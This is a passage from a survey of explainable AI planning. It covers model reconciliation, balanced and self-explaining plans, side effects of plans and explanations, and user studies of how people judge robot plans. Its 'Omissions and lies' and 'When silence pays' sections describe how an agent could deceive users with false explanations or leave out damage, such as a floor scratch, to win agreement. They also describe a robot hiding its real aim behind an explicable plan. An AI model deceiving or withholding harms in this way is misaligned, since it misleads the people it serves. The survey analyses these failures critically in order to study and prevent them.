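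The stopping point doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so a single search works for every value of $\alpha$. If the agent has several equally good plans, MEGA can choose the one that's easiest to explain, so the explanation can be shorter than the MCE for a plan the agent picked without taking explanations into account.

Checking every optimal plan in every model is slow, so the version the researchers tested checks only the first one the planner returns. This can miss solutions. Suppose Fetch's user learns that moving requires a crouch and that tucking makes the robot crouch. The user then sees two equally good plans, one with a tuck and one with a crouch, but Fetch can only carry out the one with the tuck. If the planner returns the one with the crouch, the program rejects a good explanation.

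Even this version took between 53 seconds and 93 minutes on six problems with ten model differences. With two differences, it took at most 45 seconds. The delay occurs while the agent is planning, so the user doesn't wait for an answer after asking a question.

In the paper's search-and-rescue problems, the agent's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 updates. Balanced plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one update, while fully explicable plans had a cost of 16 and needed none. The averages come from different sets of problems, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that avoiding the last update raises the plan's cost the most. Going from the best plan to a balanced one added about 2 units per update saved, and going from there to an explicable plan added 7.5. The agent may still have to explain an explicable plan, since people sometimes question those too.

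In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues use a more general objective that doesn't require the plan to look optimal at the end:

$$\alpha\, C(\pi) + \beta\, C(\mathcal{E}) + \gamma\, C_{IE}(\pi, M^R_h + \mathcal{E}).$$

The last term penalizes the plan for how odd it still looks after the explanation. Under this objective, Fetch could tuck its arm without explaining why if appearing to take one action too many mattered less than interrupting the user.

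### Plans that explain themselves

In *Expectation-Aware Planning*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019) treat telling the user something as an action in the plan, with its own cost. The planner keeps track of the real state, the state the user believes to be real, and the corrections the user has heard. It can use a physical action only if the action is possible and the user believes it is.

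For Fetch, moving would have these preconditions:

- The robot is at its starting point, with its hand tucked and its torso down.
- The user believes that the robot is at its starting point.
- If the user has heard that moving requires a tucked hand, they believe that the hand is tucked.
- If the user has heard that moving requires a crouch, they believe that the robot is crouched.

When Fetch tucks its arm, the user believes that the hand is tucked, but they believe that the robot is crouched only if they have heard that tucking also lowers the torso. So if Fetch explains only that moving requires a crouch, the planner can't follow the tuck with a move, because the user would think the move impossible.

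These preconditions ensure that the user thinks the plan works, but not that they think it's the best one. The planner therefore also tests whether the physical part of each finished plan is optimal in the updated mental model. Fetch's plan fails this test if Fetch says nothing, but passes if Fetch first explains that moving requires a tucked hand.

Sreedharan and colleagues prove that finding a plan that works in both models is PSPACE-complete, so in the worst case it is no harder than ordinary planning. The proof doesn't cover the optimality test.

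A physical action can also inform the user. In the paper's demonstration, a robot has to cross a damaged building. Its commander wrongly thinks that fire is blocking a passage on the robot's best route, that a corridor near the goal is clear, and that a door is locked. Under the paper's action costs, the best route costs 80, and the robot has to correct the commander about both the passage and the corridor. A route through the door costs 100, but the robot only has to correct the commander about the corridor, because the commander learns that the door is unlocked when the robot opens it.

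If each explanation adds 1 to a plan's total, the best route has the lower total, at 82 against 101 for the door route. If each adds 100, the door route has the lower total, at 200 against 280. The totals are equal when each explanation adds 20, which is the difference between the two routes before explanations are counted. In a version that only penalises a plan for looking suboptimal, the robot takes the door route and explains nothing.

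This only works if the commander is watching, so it doesn't help when the agent presents a plan for approval. It also takes effect late, since the robot seems to be heading for a dead end until the door opens. And the designer has to specify what people will conclude from each action, though they may conclude other things too.

The researchers compared the new method with the quick version of MEGA on 75 problems, 15 from each of five standard domains:

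| Domain | Solved by the new method | Solved by MEGA |
|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 13 | 13 |
| Elevator | 15 | 1 |
| Gripper | 5 | 6 |
| Driverlog | 4 | 2 |
| Satellite | 2 | 0 |

The new method solved 39 problems and MEGA solved 22, but nearly all the difference comes from the Elevator problems. (The paper gives a time limit of 30 minutes, but some of its average times are longer, so the real limit was probably an hour.) Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2024), in *Planning with mental models*, later brought balanced and self-explaining plans together in one journal article.

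### When the user is right

All of these methods assume that the agent's model is correct. But a difference between the two models shows only that at least one of them is wrong. If the commander says that a passage is clear and the robot's map shows it as blocked, the robot should consider how old its information is before correcting the commander. Besch and colleagues' wheelchair robot accepts what the user says about such facts.

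Changing what the agent believes about its actions is riskier, because the change affects every later plan. If Fetch deleted the preconditions requiring it to be tucked and crouched before moving, the user's three-action plan would work in its model, but the real robot could still topple. A search through possible models can find edits that make a plan work, but it can't determine whether those edits are true.

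Such a search is therefore more useful for suggesting repairs than for making them. Caglar describes how it could help people who write planning models. The search usually finds several repairs that are equally good logically, and the model's designer, who knows the real task, can choose among them.

### Making the user's plan possible

Sometimes the agent's model is right, but someone could change the task. In Caglar's example, a robot starts in a room with two doors. The user expects it to leave by door B, but it takes a longer route through door A. An ordinary explanation would be that door B is locked and the robot can't open locked doors. Planning researchers use the term *excuse* for a set of changes that would have made another plan possible. Here the excuse is unlocking door B and turning on the corridor lights, which would have let the robot take the route the user expected.

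The explanation leaves out how to get the plan the user wanted, and the excuse leaves out why the lights matter. Caglar's *actionable* explanations combine the two and add whatever is missing. Here, the robot also explains that it can't move in the dark.

Formally, the explanation $\mathcal{E}$ has to make the agent's plan optimal in the mental model, as usual. The changes $\zeta$ then have to make the user's plan $\hat{\pi}$ optimal in both the agent's model and the updated mental model:

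$$C(\hat{\pi}, M) = C^*_M \quad\text{for } M = M^R + \zeta \text{ and } M = M^R_h + \mathcal{E} + \zeta.$$

The program uses one search inside another:

1. The outer search finds an explanation, such as the one about the locked door.
2. The inner search finds the cheapest changes that would make the user's plan optimal in the updated mental model. After hearing only about the lock, the user would think that unlocking door B is enough.
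3. The program checks these changes in the agent's model. Unlocking the door isn't enough there, because the corridor is dark.
4. The outer search therefore continues until the explanation also covers the dark, and the user can see why both changes are necessary.

Sometimes no actionable explanation exists, since the user might want the robot to drive through a wall that nobody can move.

In a study that Caglar reports, 90 people watched a robot rearrange blocks in an apparently inefficient way and were given an explanation, an excuse or both. They rated, from 0 to 1, how well they understood how to get the robot to do the task their way. The average rating was 0.65 for both together, 0.47 for the excuse alone and 0.34 for the explanation alone. The combination was also significantly clearer than the excuse alone, but not than the explanation alone. Satisfaction, trust and workload didn't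 differ significantly. Participants rated their own understanding but never had to change the task themselves.

The task may also be set up to suit someone other than the user, and knowing this doesn't necessarily lead people to object. In another of Caglar's studies, 120 people guided a robot through puzzles whose designer had arranged the obstacles so that the recommended route passed advertisements, which slowed participants down. When there were only two routes, 56% of choices avoided the advertisements if the robot explained only its own limitations, but 18% did if it also explained the designer's aim. People who learned the aim trusted the designer more, and some thought they were supposed to help.

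### When the user is the one acting

If the user is carrying out a plan of their own, the agent may have to get them to change it. Caglar's example is someone in a kitchen who doesn't know there is oil on the floor. The agent looks for the fewest updates that would let the person rule out every plan that would fail.

When the agent speaks also matters. In the kitchen, it doesn't become confident that the person will fail until the fourth step, when they can no longer get back to the other stove. Caglar compared two rules in four planning domains. An agent that waited until failure seemed likely spoke too late in 48% to 96% of cases, depending on the domain and the planner it used. An agent that weighed the penalty for speaking against the expected penalty for waiting was never too late, but it usually spoke within the first three steps. The reported results don't include how often it would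 interrupt people who were going to succeed anyway.

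## Side effects of plans and of explanations

By the standard of model reconciliation, an agent can explain its plan completely without mentioning that the plan will damage something the user cares about. The explanation only has to make the plan optimal in the user's mental model, so a minimal explanation leaves out anything that doesn't affect whether the plan is optimal there. An explanation can also cause harm itself, for example by leaving the user with a false belief that they later act on. Both kinds of harm are side effects, meaning changes the agent wasn't aiming for.

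### A scratch that goes unmentioned

Suppose Fetch's wheels scratch the floor and the user doesn't know it. There are now four model differences. Three are familiar: moving requires a tucked hand (T), moving requires a crouch (C), and tucking also makes the robot crouch (A). The new one is:

- S: moving has the added effect that the floor is scratched.

No precondition or goal involves the floor, and a scratch adds nothing to the cost of a plan, so knowing S does not change which plans work in the user's mental model or what they cost. A complete explanation that includes S is still complete without it and is one update shorter, and the same is true of monotonic explanations. S can therefore never be part of a minimally complete explanation (MCE) or a minimally monotonic explanation (MME). T is still the MCE, and the MMEs are still T with A and C with A.

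A plan patch explanation does include S, because moving is part of the plan, and a model patch explanation includes everything. But both list the scratch alongside the tuck and the crouch, without marking it as the one the user might object to.

Monotonicity does not help with side effects, because it only ensures that later discoveries won't change the user's view that the plan is optimal. A user who finds the scratch will still agree that Fetch took the shortest plan.

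The result is slightly different if the goal in the mental model includes an intact floor but the goal in Fetch's own model doesn't. Suppose Fetch could protect the floor by first rolling out a mat, at a cost of 1. T alone is still complete while the user doesn't know about the scratch. Once they do, Fetch's plan doesn't achieve the goal they think Fetch has, and a five-action plan with the mat looks better. A monotonic explanation therefore has to add that Fetch isn't trying to keep the floor intact. This explanation still doesn't mention the scratch, but a user who hears it will probably ask about the floor.

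### When silence pays

The search for an MCE leaves out S because mentioning it adds an update and achieves nothing. A program that learns from people's reactions can favour leaving it out more strongly. The predictor-based method that Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues proposed in 2019 minimises the total weight of the statements plus a penalty $\alpha$ for every step that the user would find unacceptable. If each statement has a weight of 1 and Fetch explains only T, the total is 1. If Fetch also mentions the scratch and the user then objects to the move, the total is $2 + \alpha$. The method therefore favours omitting the scratch more strongly when the user is more likely to mind it.

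The same problem affects any agent whose designers judge its explanations only by whether people end up agreeing with the plan.

### Planning around side effects

One way to deal with side effects is to look for a plan that has fewer of them. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, count a change as a side effect if the plan causes it and the goal didn't ask for it. If $I$ is the starting state and $G$ is the goal, a fact $f$ is a side effect when it is true at the end of the plan but

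$$f \notin I \quad\text{and}\quad f \notin G.$$

A fact that was true at the start and is false at the end counts too. The scratch fits this definition, but so do many harmless changes. For example, Fetch and the block are no longer where they started.

Their simplest method minimises the number of changed facts. After reaching the goal, the planner must check every fact the goal doesn't mention and add a penalty of 1 for each that has changed. Two other methods count only changes that hinder other agents. One counts the goals those agents can no longer reach, and the other counts the plans that no longer work for them.

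In the main example from a 2022 paper, a truck drives to a factory and leaves oil in every cell it enters. Animals can't enter oily cells, and the truck can clean up only three. An ordinary plan changed 17 facts and blocked all three goals that the animals might have. The plan that changed the fewest facts changed 13, but it still blocked all three goals. The planner that counted blocked goals left only one blocked, but it took 38 seconds instead of half a second.

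These methods change the plan but don't determine what to tell the user. If Fetch has no mat, every way of delivering the block scratches the floor, so it can only tell the user. Fetch could still use the definition to list effects it might mention, but only if the model includes the floor. Klassen and colleagues note that people usually write planning models by hand for a specific task, often without the terms needed to describe side effects.

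### What the user didn't think to ask for

The user may not have asked Fetch to protect the floor because it never occurred to them that driving could damage it. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) traces incomplete goals to this kind of gap in the user's beliefs.

In their example, a user asks a robot for a cup of tea. The robot's best plan uses the nearest tea leaves, poor ones at the bottom of a cupboard. The user suggests a plan in which the robot climbs a ladder to fetch better leaves, not knowing that it can't climb. The robot can simulate this plan in the mental model to see what the user expects to be true at the end. The user's real goal must be some part of that outcome. It could include the good leaves or the use of the ladder, so the robot has to ask.

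Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that asking people whether their stated goal is complete won't work, because they can't list requirements they have never thought of. The robot has to ask about particular outcomes.

In the user's mental model, the three-action plan leaves the floor intact, but in Fetch's own model every plan without a mat scratches it. Fetch could therefore ask, "Do I need to avoid scratching the floor?", which also tells the user about the scratch. A leading question can spoil an explanation when the agent is trying to find out what the user knows, but here it gives the user useful information. Fetch might also ask whether its arm may end up tucked, since the user's plan doesn't lead to that either and the method doesn't distinguish unexpected effects that matter from those that don't.

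Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, extend the idea to tasks with uncertain outcomes, where the user specifies rewards instead of a goal. The agent works out which policies, or rules for acting in each state, are optimal in the mental model. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It lists the states that none of these policies would visit. The user may want the agent to avoid some of them.
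2. It lists the states that all of these policies would visit. The user may want the agent to reach some of them.
3. It looks in its own model for a policy that avoids the first list and reaches the second.
4. If there isn't one, it asks the user about the states that cause the conflict, updates the lists and tries again.

They tested the method on grid worlds of up to 12 by 12 cells, with a program answering the questions. The method asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions per problem on average and took less than four minutes. A simplified version of an older method, which asks no questions, broke about one to six of the user's expectations on average.

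Sometimes asking isn't enough. In another of their examples, the user has mixed up two switches, one that leads to a safe state and one that leads to an unsafe state. Any reward that seems right to this user will make the robot press the wrong switch. If the robot presses the right one, the user will think it has made a mistake, so the robot also has to explain which switch is which.

Both papers assume that the agent already has the user's mental model. Their methods help the agent decide what to ask and what to do, but neither paper tests a rule for choosing explanations.

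### Three possible repairs

An agent could disclose side effects in at least three ways. These are proposals, and none of the experiments described here tests them.

The simplest approach is mandatory disclosure. A designer or user lists the kinds of effect that the agent must always mention, such as damage to property, and the agent looks for the shortest complete explanation that includes them. It can use the ordinary search, but must start from a mental model that already contains the mandatory updates, because these can change what else the user needs to hear. With damage on the list, Fetch would explain T and S. The agent doesn't need to know what this user minds, but it must either know which listed effects they have already heard about or repeat them every time. Mandatory disclosure misses effects that nobody thought to list, and people will stop paying attention to the list if it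 is too long.

The second is a penalty for harmful omissions. Among the complete explanations, the agent chooses the one that minimises

$$|\mathcal{E}| + \sum_{s \in W} p(s)\,h(s),$$

where $W$ is the set of the plan's side effects that the explanation leaves out, $p(s)$ is the probability that the user doesn't know about side effect $s$, and $h(s)$ is the harm of not knowing, measured in updates. Fetch should mention the scratch if $p(S)\,h(S)$ is greater than 1. If there is an 80% chance that the user doesn't know, and not knowing would be as bad as hearing five extra updates, the penalty is 4 and Fetch speaks up. The agent now needs to estimate both what the user knows and what they care about. It also has to base $h$ on what the user stands to lose, because a value based on how well they take the news would bring back the incentive to keep quiet.

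*Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, by Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, provides a possible basis for such a penalty. Their planner assigns weights to the beliefs people could end up with and maximises the total. If false beliefs about the floor had a negative weight, Fetch would have a reason to correct them.

They tested the planner on problems in which simulated agents pass on secrets. On one problem with four agents, the plan grew from 4 actions to 11 when every true belief earned a point. In another test on that problem, every misconception earned a point, and the planner found a plan that created 11 misconceptions. Whether the planner informs or misleads people depends on the weights. The beliefs in these tests were about secrets, not about how an agent's actions work, and the planner didn't have to choose an explanation for a plan.

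The third repair is to tell the user about the scratch before moving. If the user objects, Fetch adds an intact floor to its goal and finds the five-action plan with the mat. S is now part of the MCE, because the mat looks pointless to a user who doesn't know about the scratch. The agent hears the user's preferences instead of having to predict them, but the user has to be available to answer before the damage is done. The agent still needs one of the other two repairs to decide which effects to mention.

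### What an explanation leaves behind

Epistemic side effects are changes to what someone knows or believes that weren't part of the agent's objective (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, *Epistemic Side Effects*, 2023). They include false beliefs and ignorance, but true beliefs can also do harm. For example, if a virtual assistant correctly tells Bob that the mall is open, he may go there and catch a disease that is spreading.

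An explanation's side effects are the changes in the user's beliefs beyond the intended ones. A user who hears only that Fetch must tuck its arm before driving may conclude that nothing else is required. They may also assume that, since the robot explained this, it would have mentioned any damage to the floor. The search can't account for these inferences, because it changes the mental model only where the agent gives an update.

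Designers could add likely inferences by hand. In their work on self-explaining plans, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest a simple rule for actions: if an effect happens only under some condition, someone who sees the effect will infer the condition. Explanations would need their own rules, based on what people actually conclude from them.

Explaining one plan can also make a later plan puzzling. Suppose Fetch has explained T. The next day its arm is already tucked and its torso is down, but the user thinks the arm is out. Fetch picks up a block, moves, and puts the block down. The user would have expected this plan before hearing T, but now it looks impossible. An MME wouldn't prevent this, because it protects only the plan it was made for. An agent that could predict its next few tasks could also test each candidate explanation against its plans for those tasks.

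Klassen and colleagues' experiments show how an agent might take such consequences into account. A robot cooks a meal, and then a person uses the same kitchen. The person can't see what the robot did or what is inside closed cupboards. At the end of its task, the robot receives

$$\alpha_1 r + \gamma\,\alpha_2\,\mathbb{E}\,[V(h, s)],$$

where $r$ is its ordinary reward, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are weights. $V(h,s)$ is the total reward the person can then expect if the kitchen is in state $s$ and they have observed $h$. The expected value $\mathbb{E}$ allows for the robot's uncertainty about what the person will do. If the person's observations mislead them about the kitchen, they will choose worse actions and $V$ will be lower.

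With this reward, the robot put utensils and dishes back where the person expected them. A robot with only the ordinary reward put them all in one cupboard to save time. As a result, the person lost 7 points in one test and never found what they needed in another. The ordinary robot also knocked over a wet-floor sign, and the person slipped. The considerate robot lost 2 points by going round the sign.

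An agent could choose explanations in the same way, by estimating how well the user will do after hearing each one. If the user is about to send Fetch across a new wooden floor ten times, knowing about the scratch would help them, even if it makes them like the plan less. But the robot in the kitchen never explains anything, and the researchers wrote the person's possible behaviour by hand. The method also doesn't penalize a false belief that never lowers the person's reward.

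### Omissions and lies

In model reconciliation, every update must agree with the agent's model. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati examine what happens without that rule.

In their example, a commander asks a robot for a photo of a swimming pool and wonders why it plans to go through the pump room instead of taking a direct route. The true explanation is that rubble blocks the way in two places. Later the commander notices that a wall beside the pool has collapsed and asks why the robot didn't come in there. The robot has to add that this way is blocked too. It could have avoided the second question by choosing a different pair of updates that was monotonic and no longer than the first.

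Without the rule, a single update would be enough. The robot could falsely say that there is no door between it and the pool, that rubble is blocking the door, or that a monster is waiting on the other side. Each of these claims rules out every direct route, so an agent that prefers short explanations would choose one of them over the true explanation.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati call the first of these a lie of omission, because the robot denies part of its own model, and the other two lies of commission. This use of the term is unusual, since saying that a door doesn't exist is an ordinary false statement. In everyday speech, a lie of omission is closer to what Fetch does when it leaves out the scratch. Chakraborti and Kambhampati discuss such omissions separately and point out that any search for the shortest explanation produces them, while someone would have to program the other kinds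 of deception deliberately.

They also point out that lying is computationally harder, because there are many more false models than true ones to search. This may be a weak safeguard, since a search that tries the shortest explanations first can stop at the first lie that works. In the pool example, that lie has only one update.

An agent can also mislead people without saying anything. In another version of the example, the robot takes the route over the rubble, as the commander expects, but its real aim is to relax by the pool. The plan is perfectly explicable, so the commander never asks about it.

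People might sometimes want an agent to lie. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues describe "white lies", which replace a true explanation that would take too long. They cite user studies in which people seemed open to deception if it was guaranteed to help the team. A real agent can't guarantee that, because its sensors may be faulty or it may have overlooked something. Sreedharan and colleagues expect people to be much less forgiving of a lie that goes wrong than of an honest mistake.

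Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare deception by an agent to deception in medicine, where doctors once deceived patients more freely. When the treatment failed, the verdict nearly always went against the doctor for not getting proper consent. They conclude that designers should either avoid deception or get people's consent to it in advance. Consent would be easier to get for omissions, since a user could ask for short explanations and still insist on hearing about any damage.

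### Trusting the agent too much

An explanation can also make people trust an agent when they shouldn't. Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023), citing earlier research, write in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study* that explanations encourage "inappropriate compliance", meaning that people follow faulty advice. They also report early results from their own study, which used a driving simulator like the one Silva and colleagues used. The study had no condition without explanations, so it can't show whether explanations made people more compliant.

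Like Silva and colleagues, they found that people followed wrong advice less often with sentences than with pictures. The 2026 study of news articles gives more direct evidence of misplaced trust, since people's confidence rose even when the language model's answer differed from the reference label.

In the driving study, the explanation for wrong advice contained a clue that something was wrong. Model reconciliation provides no such clue, because its explanations present errors in the agent's model in the same way as facts. Suppose a robot's map wrongly shows a passage as blocked, and its commander, who correctly believes it is clear, asks why the robot is taking a longer route. The robot replies that the passage is blocked. If the commander believes it, the plan becomes optimal in the mental model and the explanation counts as a success, even though it has removed the commander's doubt,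 which was the best available evidence that the map was wrong.

The robot could reduce this risk by explaining how it knows, for example that its camera showed rubble there two hours ago. The commander could then judge whether the information is out of date. A standard model update cannot include the source, because it records only what is true in the agent's model.

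## Testing explanations with people

In the formal theory, an explanation works if the agent's plan is optimal in the updated mental model. A program can check that without a user. To find out whether an explanation works for a person, researchers can test whether people judge the plan correctly, hold correct beliefs about the task, or can predict what the agent will do next. They can also ask how satisfied people are and how much they trust the agent.

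These measures can give different results. If Fetch explains only that it must tuck its arm before moving, the user can judge its plan correctly. But they will still make a wrong prediction when Fetch's arm is tucked and its torso is up, because they don't know that it must also crouch.

The main tests of model reconciliation with people are two studies of the search-and-rescue example, in which a robot inside a damaged building has a more accurate map than its human teammate. Chakraborti and colleagues first reported them in 2018, and Sreedharan and colleagues described them more fully in a 2021 article.

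### People explaining a robot's plans

In one study, students played the robot. Each saw the true map with a plan drawn on it, next to a teammate's map that could show rubble in the wrong places. They had to convince the teammate that the plan would work and was the best available by marking changes on the teammate's map, and they could add written comments. Each student explained 12 plans. The researchers dropped five people who had misunderstood the instructions and kept 22. Of these, 12 could say as much as they liked and 10 had to use as little information as possible.

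The researchers compared each explanation with those their algorithms would have produced. People with no limit mostly listed every difference, which is a model patch explanation (MPE). People who had to be brief mostly gave a minimally complete explanation (MCE). Few people in either group gave a plan patch explanation (PPE).

Sreedharan and colleagues had expected people to leave out irrelevant details without being asked. They suggest that people included these details because the full lists were fairly short and nobody was in a hurry. The study therefore supports the claim that people produce MCEs when they have to be brief, but not that they do so by default.

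*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still cites the map studies as evidence that model reconciliation is a natural and effective way to explain plans. The study in which people gave explanations can't show that it's natural, because the instructions told them to explain by marking changes on a map. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge this priming. They took model differences as their starting point and wanted to know which ones people would choose.

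The optional comments are better evidence of what people do naturally. Most people agreed that map changes were necessary to explain their plans, but they were less sure that map changes were sufficient. (The article's summary of results says that they largely agreed on both.) Some people added reasoning that none of the algorithms produces:

- They compared the cost of the robot's route with the cost of an alternative.
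- They argued against one or two routes that the teammate was likely to have in mind, instead of ruling out every route.
- They left out facts that the teammate could infer from what the robot had already done. If it has driven through a corridor, the corridor must be clear.

### People judging a robot's plans

In the other study, 27 people played the human commander. On each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's route and had to decide whether it was the best one or just one that worked. They could ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map, or pass and go on to the next map. Their pay depended partly on their score:

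| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Judging the plan correctly | +50 |
| Judging it incorrectly | −20 |
| Asking for an explanation | −5 |
| Passing | 0 |
| Accepting a plan that can't work | −400 |

All of the plans were workable, but the players didn't know that. On six maps, the robot always used its own best plan. On the others, it sometimes used an explicable plan or a compromise between its best plan and an explicable one. Players who asked about one of the robot's best plans received an MCE, an MPE or a PPE at random.

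Among players who asked for an explanation, most judged the plan correctly with all three types. The researchers write that people were "overwhelmingly able to identify the correct choice", but they show the accuracy for each type only in a chart, without stating the percentages. The result is limited evidence that players understood the explanations, because after an MCE or an MPE the correct answer was always that the plan was the best one. A player who simply trusted the robot would have been right every time in those cases.

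The PPEs were a better test. On some maps, a PPE showed that the plan worked but didn't rule out a better one, so the correct answer was that the plan might not be optimal. Most people got this right too, which suggests they were reasoning about the updated map.

However, the article is inconsistent about how many maps were like this. Its description of the experiment says that a PPE couldn't prove optimality on four maps, while its results say five and list them. If four is correct, the researchers counted wrong answers as right on one map. (It's also unclear how they defined a PPE, since the formal definition would make it empty here. They presumably used the map changes along the robot's route.)

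The accuracy figures leave out everyone who didn't ask for an explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues say this is because these people's picture of the task may have differed from the map on the screen. But people who ask may also be more careful than people who don't. The study had no group that asked for an explanation and didn't get one, so it can't show how many of the correct answers were due to the explanations.

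It's also unclear how far the results apply beyond maps. A map correction appears where it matters, and people can trace the alternative routes by eye. To understand that tucking Fetch's arm also lowers its torso, a user has to work out what follows from a rule, which may be much harder.

### When people ask for an explanation

According to the theory, people should ask about a plan that looks suboptimal on their map and accept one that looks optimal. Players did ask less often about explicable plans, but they still asked in roughly a third of cases. They also didn't ask in about 40% of cases where the plan should have puzzled them.

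Sreedharan and colleagues attribute the unnecessary questions to the game, which rewarded caution, and to people being imperfect planners. The scoring supports the first reason. Players lost 5 points for each question, but a right answer scored 70 points more than a wrong one, so asking was worthwhile if an explanation raised the chance of a correct answer by more than about 7 percentage points. A player who asked about all 12 plans and judged them all correctly would score 540, just enough for the top bonus.

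The researchers attribute the missing questions to the limits of people's reasoning. But the instructions told players that the robot's map might differ from theirs, which could explain both results. A player who doubts their own map has a reason to ask about a plan that looks optimal on it. They can also guess that a strange route is the best one because the robot knows something they don't. The basic theory leaves out both possibilities because it assumes that users are certain of their own model. The researchers could check this explanation by reporting how the players who didn't ask judged the strange plans. If those players mostly called the plans optimal, they were probably relying on the robot's better information.

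The exact rates are uncertain. Chakraborti and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the rates came from 382 cases that needed an explanation, 25 with compromise plans, and 40 with explicable plans, a total of 447. But 27 people with 12 maps each could produce only 324 cases. Even if the figure of 40 is right, a rate of one third in so few cases is compatible with a true rate of about 20% to 50%.

An average may also describe few of the players well. The 2018 report found two clusters of people, one much more inclined to ask than the other. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest using each person's rate of asking to set how readily the agent explains a plan instead of changing it. That would be risky if the rate mostly reflects how heavily a particular game penalizes asking.

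*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) asked about surprise directly. Its 33 participants saw six household scenarios in which a robot did something unexpected, rated how surprised they were, and said whether they wanted an explanation. Asking both questions separates being puzzled by a plan from thinking it's worth asking about, which the map game couldn't do.

### Comparing different explanations

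The map studies compared kinds of model reconciliation with each other, but not with other ways of explaining a plan. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes an obvious alternative, in which the user adds a restriction and the program plans again. If a user asks why Fetch tucked its arm, the program forbids tucking and looks for another plan. It would then report that Fetch can't deliver the block without tucking its arm.

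This method has the big practical advantage of not needing a mental model. But the user learns only that the delivery requires Fetch to tuck its arm, not that moving does. They might then expect Fetch to tuck its arm whenever it handles a block, even if it stays in place. An experiment could compare the two methods by giving each person an answer from one of them, then asking what Fetch will do when it handles a block without moving.

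Some later studies compare model reconciliation with alternatives. Caglar compared it with telling people what would make their own plan possible, and Vasileiou and colleagues compared it with a dialogue.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) compares two ways of explaining plans. The researchers randomly assigned 65 people to explanations from templates and 66 to conversations with a language model. They paid each person a bonus based on the best plan that person reached, which is a more useful measure than whether people liked the explanation. But the study had no group without explanations, and the researchers kept only people who had used the explanation tool at least once. If one version discouraged more people from using the tool, excluding them would bias the comparison.

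*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) does include a group without explanations. An agent had learned to make coffee in a simple video game, using made-up recipes. The researchers then changed its surroundings so that it failed, and 70 people had to work out what had changed. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. One group also saw a generated picture next to each snapshot, showing what the agent had expected its surroundings to look like.

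| What the researchers changed | Correct with the pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an unimportant object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

People chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The pictures clearly helped, and people who saw them took no longer to answer than people who didn't. This is encouraging for model reconciliation, because the pictures also show where the agent's expectations differ from what the user sees. But people could have found many of the answers by comparing two images, and the study didn't test whether they could predict the agent's behaviour in a new situation.

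### Predicting what the agent will do

*How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) describes prediction as one way to measure how good a user's mental model is. This test is demanding because a user can accept an explanation without being able to use it to make predictions.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, used this test with 29 people. The participants watched agents search a damaged building for victims and predicted an agent's next action, first without an explanation and then with one. The study compared four kinds:

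- A language model wrote the explanation from a list of the tests that led to the agent's action. The list came from a decision tree trained to imitate the agent.
- A language model wrote it from examples of the agent's past behaviour.
- A program put the list of tests into words using a template.
- A human expert wrote it.

With the language model's explanation from the decision tree, people's odds of predicting correctly were 4 times as high as with no explanation, 14 times as high as with the past examples and 18 times as high as with the template. All three differences were significant. These figures suggest that people predicted worse with the past examples or the template than with no explanation. Someone with a 50% chance of being right without an explanation would have about an 80% chance with the language model's explanation, the best automatic one, but only 22% with the past examples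 and 18% with the template.

People didn't notice all of this. They rated the explanations that were based on past examples about as helpful as the best automatic ones. In interviews, some said that those explanations didn't fit what the agent was doing but could have been true of a different agent. People also preferred the human expert's explanations to the best automatic ones, although they predicted about equally well with both.

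Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect false statements in explanations, but their data are too imprecise to establish this. The odds that people would mark an explanation as false were 1.6 times as high when it contained a false statement, with a margin of error from about 0.3 to 10.

The participants were also predicting the action that the explanation was about. A better test uses a new situation. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people who asked why a team of agents hadn't done a task saw an explanation on one map and then predicted the team's behaviour on another. Across this and two other kinds of question, they answered significantly more questions correctly than with a baseline explanation.

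In *HiBRIDGE* (2026), participants watched clips of a robot talking with two people. Each clip stopped just before the robot stepped in, and participants predicted what it would do before seeing any explanation of that clip. This tested whether they had learned a general pattern from earlier explanations.

Information about a robot may improve people's predictions of its behavior only a little. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), people received four kinds of information about a robot and predicted whether it would succeed. Only an estimate of its success rate significantly improved their predictions, which were then right 61.9% of the time. Preferences among the four varied widely, so asking people which they liked wouldn't have identified the one that helped.

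### Measuring satisfaction and trust

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation, whatever its quality, makes people more satisfied than none, and supports this with an assistant that teaches chess. A study that compares how satisfied people are with and without an explanation can therefore make a useless explanation look good.

One solution is to include a group that gets an empty explanation, such as "Fetch tucked its arm because its plan included tucking its arm". *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compares a group that gets no explanations with one that gets empty explanations and one that gets explanations people can act on. After practising, everyone solves ten new problems under a time limit. If people do better after a real explanation than after an empty one, the content must have helped.

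Trust is even harder to interpret. In the second map study, most players strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. But they answered only at the end, and their requests for explanations didn't clearly fall during the game, although growing trust might have reduced them. In Singh and colleagues' study, people who saw the pictures reported more trust, although the agent had failed in all four scenarios.

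More trust is good only if the agent deserves it. Besch and colleagues propose a user study of whether people find their wheelchair robot's explanations helpful and trust the robot more as a result. By that measure, an explanation would fail if it correctly made a user more cautious about a robot that often misses objects.

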